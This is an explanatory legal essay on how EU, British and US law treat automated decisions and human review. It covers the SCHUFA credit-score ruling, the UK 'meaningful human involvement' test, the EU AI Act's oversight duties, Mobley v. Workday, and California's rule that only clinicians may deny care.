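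The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU court reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

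Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that the score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The court gave the word a broad meaning that includes the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

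SCHUFA's defence relied on the person at the bank who made the final choice. But the court treated the score itself as the decision, and nobody at the bank took part in producing the score. That person therefore didn't matter under the second condition, which requires the decision to be solely automated. The bank's behaviour mattered only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected the applicant. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" is therefore an automated decision in its own right.

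The court mainly argued that the opposite reading would leave a gap in legal protection. People subject to automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. If the law treated only the bank as making the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank generally couldn't provide it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

This is awkward for SCHUFA, because the same score may be an automated decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but not at a bank that treats the score as one factor among ten. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses its scores. The right to human intervention also fits poorly here, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a score but can't grant a loan.

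The argument about the gap also depends on two separate organisations being involved. A hospital or immigration office that runs its own tool makes the decision itself and has access to the method, or can at least demand it from the supplier. The court's broad definition of a decision might still cover such a tool, but the judgment does not settle the point.

### What would show that a bank draws strongly on a score

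The court did not set a percentage. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding about low scores and did not need to consider how often banks departed from high ones. This affects how an institution should count departures. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 9,000 have adequate scores and 1,000 have low ones. Staff refuse 2,200 applications with adequate scores for other reasons and approve 20 with low scores. They have departed from the score in 22% of all cases, which seems to show independent judgment, but in only 2% of the cases with low scores.

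Even a departure rate of 2% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because staff might have refused the same people without it. To find out, a bank could hide the score in a random half of the low-scoring applications. Two banks with the same record might then get very different results:

| Per 1,000 low-scoring applications | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when staff can see the score | 970 | 970 |
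| Refused when staff can't see the score | 940 | 450 |

The score adds 30 refusals at Bank A and 520 at Bank B. On the evidence the EU court used, both banks would probably draw strongly on the score, since both refuse almost everyone with a low one. A test based on what the score changes would cover only Bank B. That test better fits Article 22's purpose of protecting people from the risks of automated processing, but an applicant could hardly prove that a bank meets it, because only the bank can run the experiment. The experiment is unnecessary if staff say they can't decide at all without the score.

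When a bank has a fixed cut-off, its existing records may be enough to show whether the cut-off influences staff. If staff approve 70% of applicants one point above the cut-off and 8% of those one point below it, the applicants' finances can hardly explain the difference. Albright used this kind of comparison on Kentucky's bail recommendations. But it measures only the influence of the cut-off, and a score may also influence staff gradually across its range.

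Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the EU ruling two weeks later, in a case about software that the public employment service had planned to use. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, and a counsellor had the final say about what help each person received. A lower court had found that the counsellor's role kept the software outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the software's result determined what counsellors did.

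In February 2025, the EU court returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It did not define "strongly" any more precisely.

Regulators may apply the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data-protection commissioner published an opinion on the day of the judgment comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make. The opinion doesn't bind courts. It is also unclear how the judgment's reasoning would apply to a summary that gives no probability and proposes no outcome, such as a summary of an asylum interview.

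### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is automated processing used to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

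This test concerns the reviewer's work, whereas the EU court considered the effect of the score, so the two approaches can lead to opposite results. A loan officer who reads every file carefully and agrees with 97% of low scores may well be meaningfully involved under the British test, although the score could still count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. An officer who rejects every fifth score without opening the file departs from the software often enough to weaken a claim that the bank draws strongly on it, but few people would call that involvement meaningful. To apply the British test, a regulator therefore needs to know what the reviewer had time to read, whether they understood it, and whether they could change the outcome. The complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool raises the same factual questions.

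The consequences of failing the test are also milder in Britain. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it, lets them comment on and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Before the bill became law, Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that it would remove the existing right for all decisions that don't use such data.

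These safeguards depend on the organisation recognising that its decisions are automated. If a manager believes a quick human check is meaningful, the organisation won't tell applicants they can contest an automated decision, and the applicants are unlikely to find out. This seems to be common in hiring. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the ICO's conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, apparently without realising it. The employers were not a random sample, so this doesn't show how many British firms make the same mistake.

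The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision there counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it, so an officer could approve every recommendation unread and the decisions would still not count as entirely automated. The Act's other test is stricter because it includes the word "meaningful".

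The ICO is still developing its interpretation. The ICO's *What is ADM* tells organisations to ask whether their system makes a decision about a person and whether that decision is significant and solely automated. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, took comments until 29 May and promised a final version that summer. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably in 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) also describes it as forthcoming. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more force than the guidance.

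### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, approaches the problem from the design of the software. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, asylum and the courts. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be able to do two things that bear directly on first assessments:

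- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The evidence for the awareness requirement is weak, since even the trained doctors in Lahore followed planted errors. The power to override removes one obstacle, because a reviewer who spots a mistake needs a way to correct it. But a provider can satisfy that part of Article 14 with a system whose users never override anything.

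The Act doesn't require reviewers to justify overriding a system's assessment, and it doesn't generally require overrides to be logged. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those events might include overrides, but the Act doesn't specify this. The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them.

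Another article gives some organisations a reason to record more. People subject to a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the part a listed high-risk system played in it. An office that kept neither the recommendation nor the reviewer's response would struggle to answer truthfully. This duty applies whether the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the software, so it is less one-sided than the Home Office's rule.

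The order of work can also affect whether the duties apply at all. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it is meant to improve the result of a completed human activity. It can also be exempt if it detects departures from earlier decision patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Some human-first systems might qualify. Systems that profile people can't be exempt, which rules out most risk scores.

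None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to postpone those for stand-alone systems, including hiring software. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule for somebody challenging a credit score.

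### Workday and the employers who use it

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and every application failed. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

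Workday's answer resembles SCHUFA's. The company told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Liability under American anti-discrimination law doesn't depend on whether a decision was solely automated, so the dispute was about whether a software supplier can be liable as an employer.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company that screens job applicants for an employer can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and a company can become an agent by taking over a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses software or a person reading résumés. Judge Rita Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly built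 a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. The judge reasoned that without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

The judge also relied on Mobley's allegation that the software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". A hospital that tells software to reject applicants without a nursing licence has made the choice itself, but the vendor plays a much larger part if its software ranks the licensed nurses and rejects the bottom half.

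In May 2025, the judge let the case against Workday proceed on behalf of other applicants after finding that the company's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. On 22 June 2026, she also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes her ruling that Workday is "directly liable" for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf, so its liability does not depend on its customers'. She rejected one plaintiff's new race claim and an attempt to sue Workday over its own recruitment, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday,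 Inc*.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. At this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. Evidence that recruiters often opened low-ranked applications and interviewed some of those applicants would support Workday's account that employers were in control. If nobody opened those applications, employers had little control beyond the ability to change the settings.

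Montgomery argues that institutions switch between two excuses, blaming either the software or the human reviewer, whichever is convenient. Her example of the first is Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. She says Workday uses the second excuse. The comparison is unfair to Workday if employers do exercise the control Workday says they do.

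### Insurers that must have a clinician say no

California's rules for health insurers specify who must make the decision, so the state doesn't have to measure reliance on the first assessment. Insurers review whether the care a doctor requests is medically necessary, and many use software to do it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

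The law leaves insurers free to approve care automatically. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may cost the patient treatment, so the legislature put the human check where the patient has more to lose. Software must also use information about the individual patient and can't base its conclusion solely on data about a group. (SCHUFA's method, by comparison, starts from the assumption that people resemble their group.)

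The duty to give reasons follows the same pattern. When an insurer denies care, it must send the patient a clear explanation with the criteria it used and the clinical reasons. The written notice to the requesting doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. An approval only has to specify the service. A clinician who accepts the software's recommendation to deny treatment therefore creates more paperwork than one who rejects it, whereas a Home Office caseworker has more to write when rejecting a recommendation. If extra writing discourages people, the insurance rules would discourage clinicians from denying care.

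The law doesn't require the clinician to form a view before seeing the software's recommendation, or to spend a minimum time on the file. Suppose a physician gets 60 recommended denials an hour, each with a letter drafted by the software. One minute is not enough to consider a patient's history, so signing all 60 letters in that hour would breach the duty to review that history. But the letters would look much like those from a physician who had read everything.

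State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance and results. To find out whether clinicians are making the decisions, an inspector would need to know how often they reject a recommended denial, and how often clinicians who can't see the recommendation deny care in a sample of the same files. The law doesn't specifically require insurers to collect either figure.
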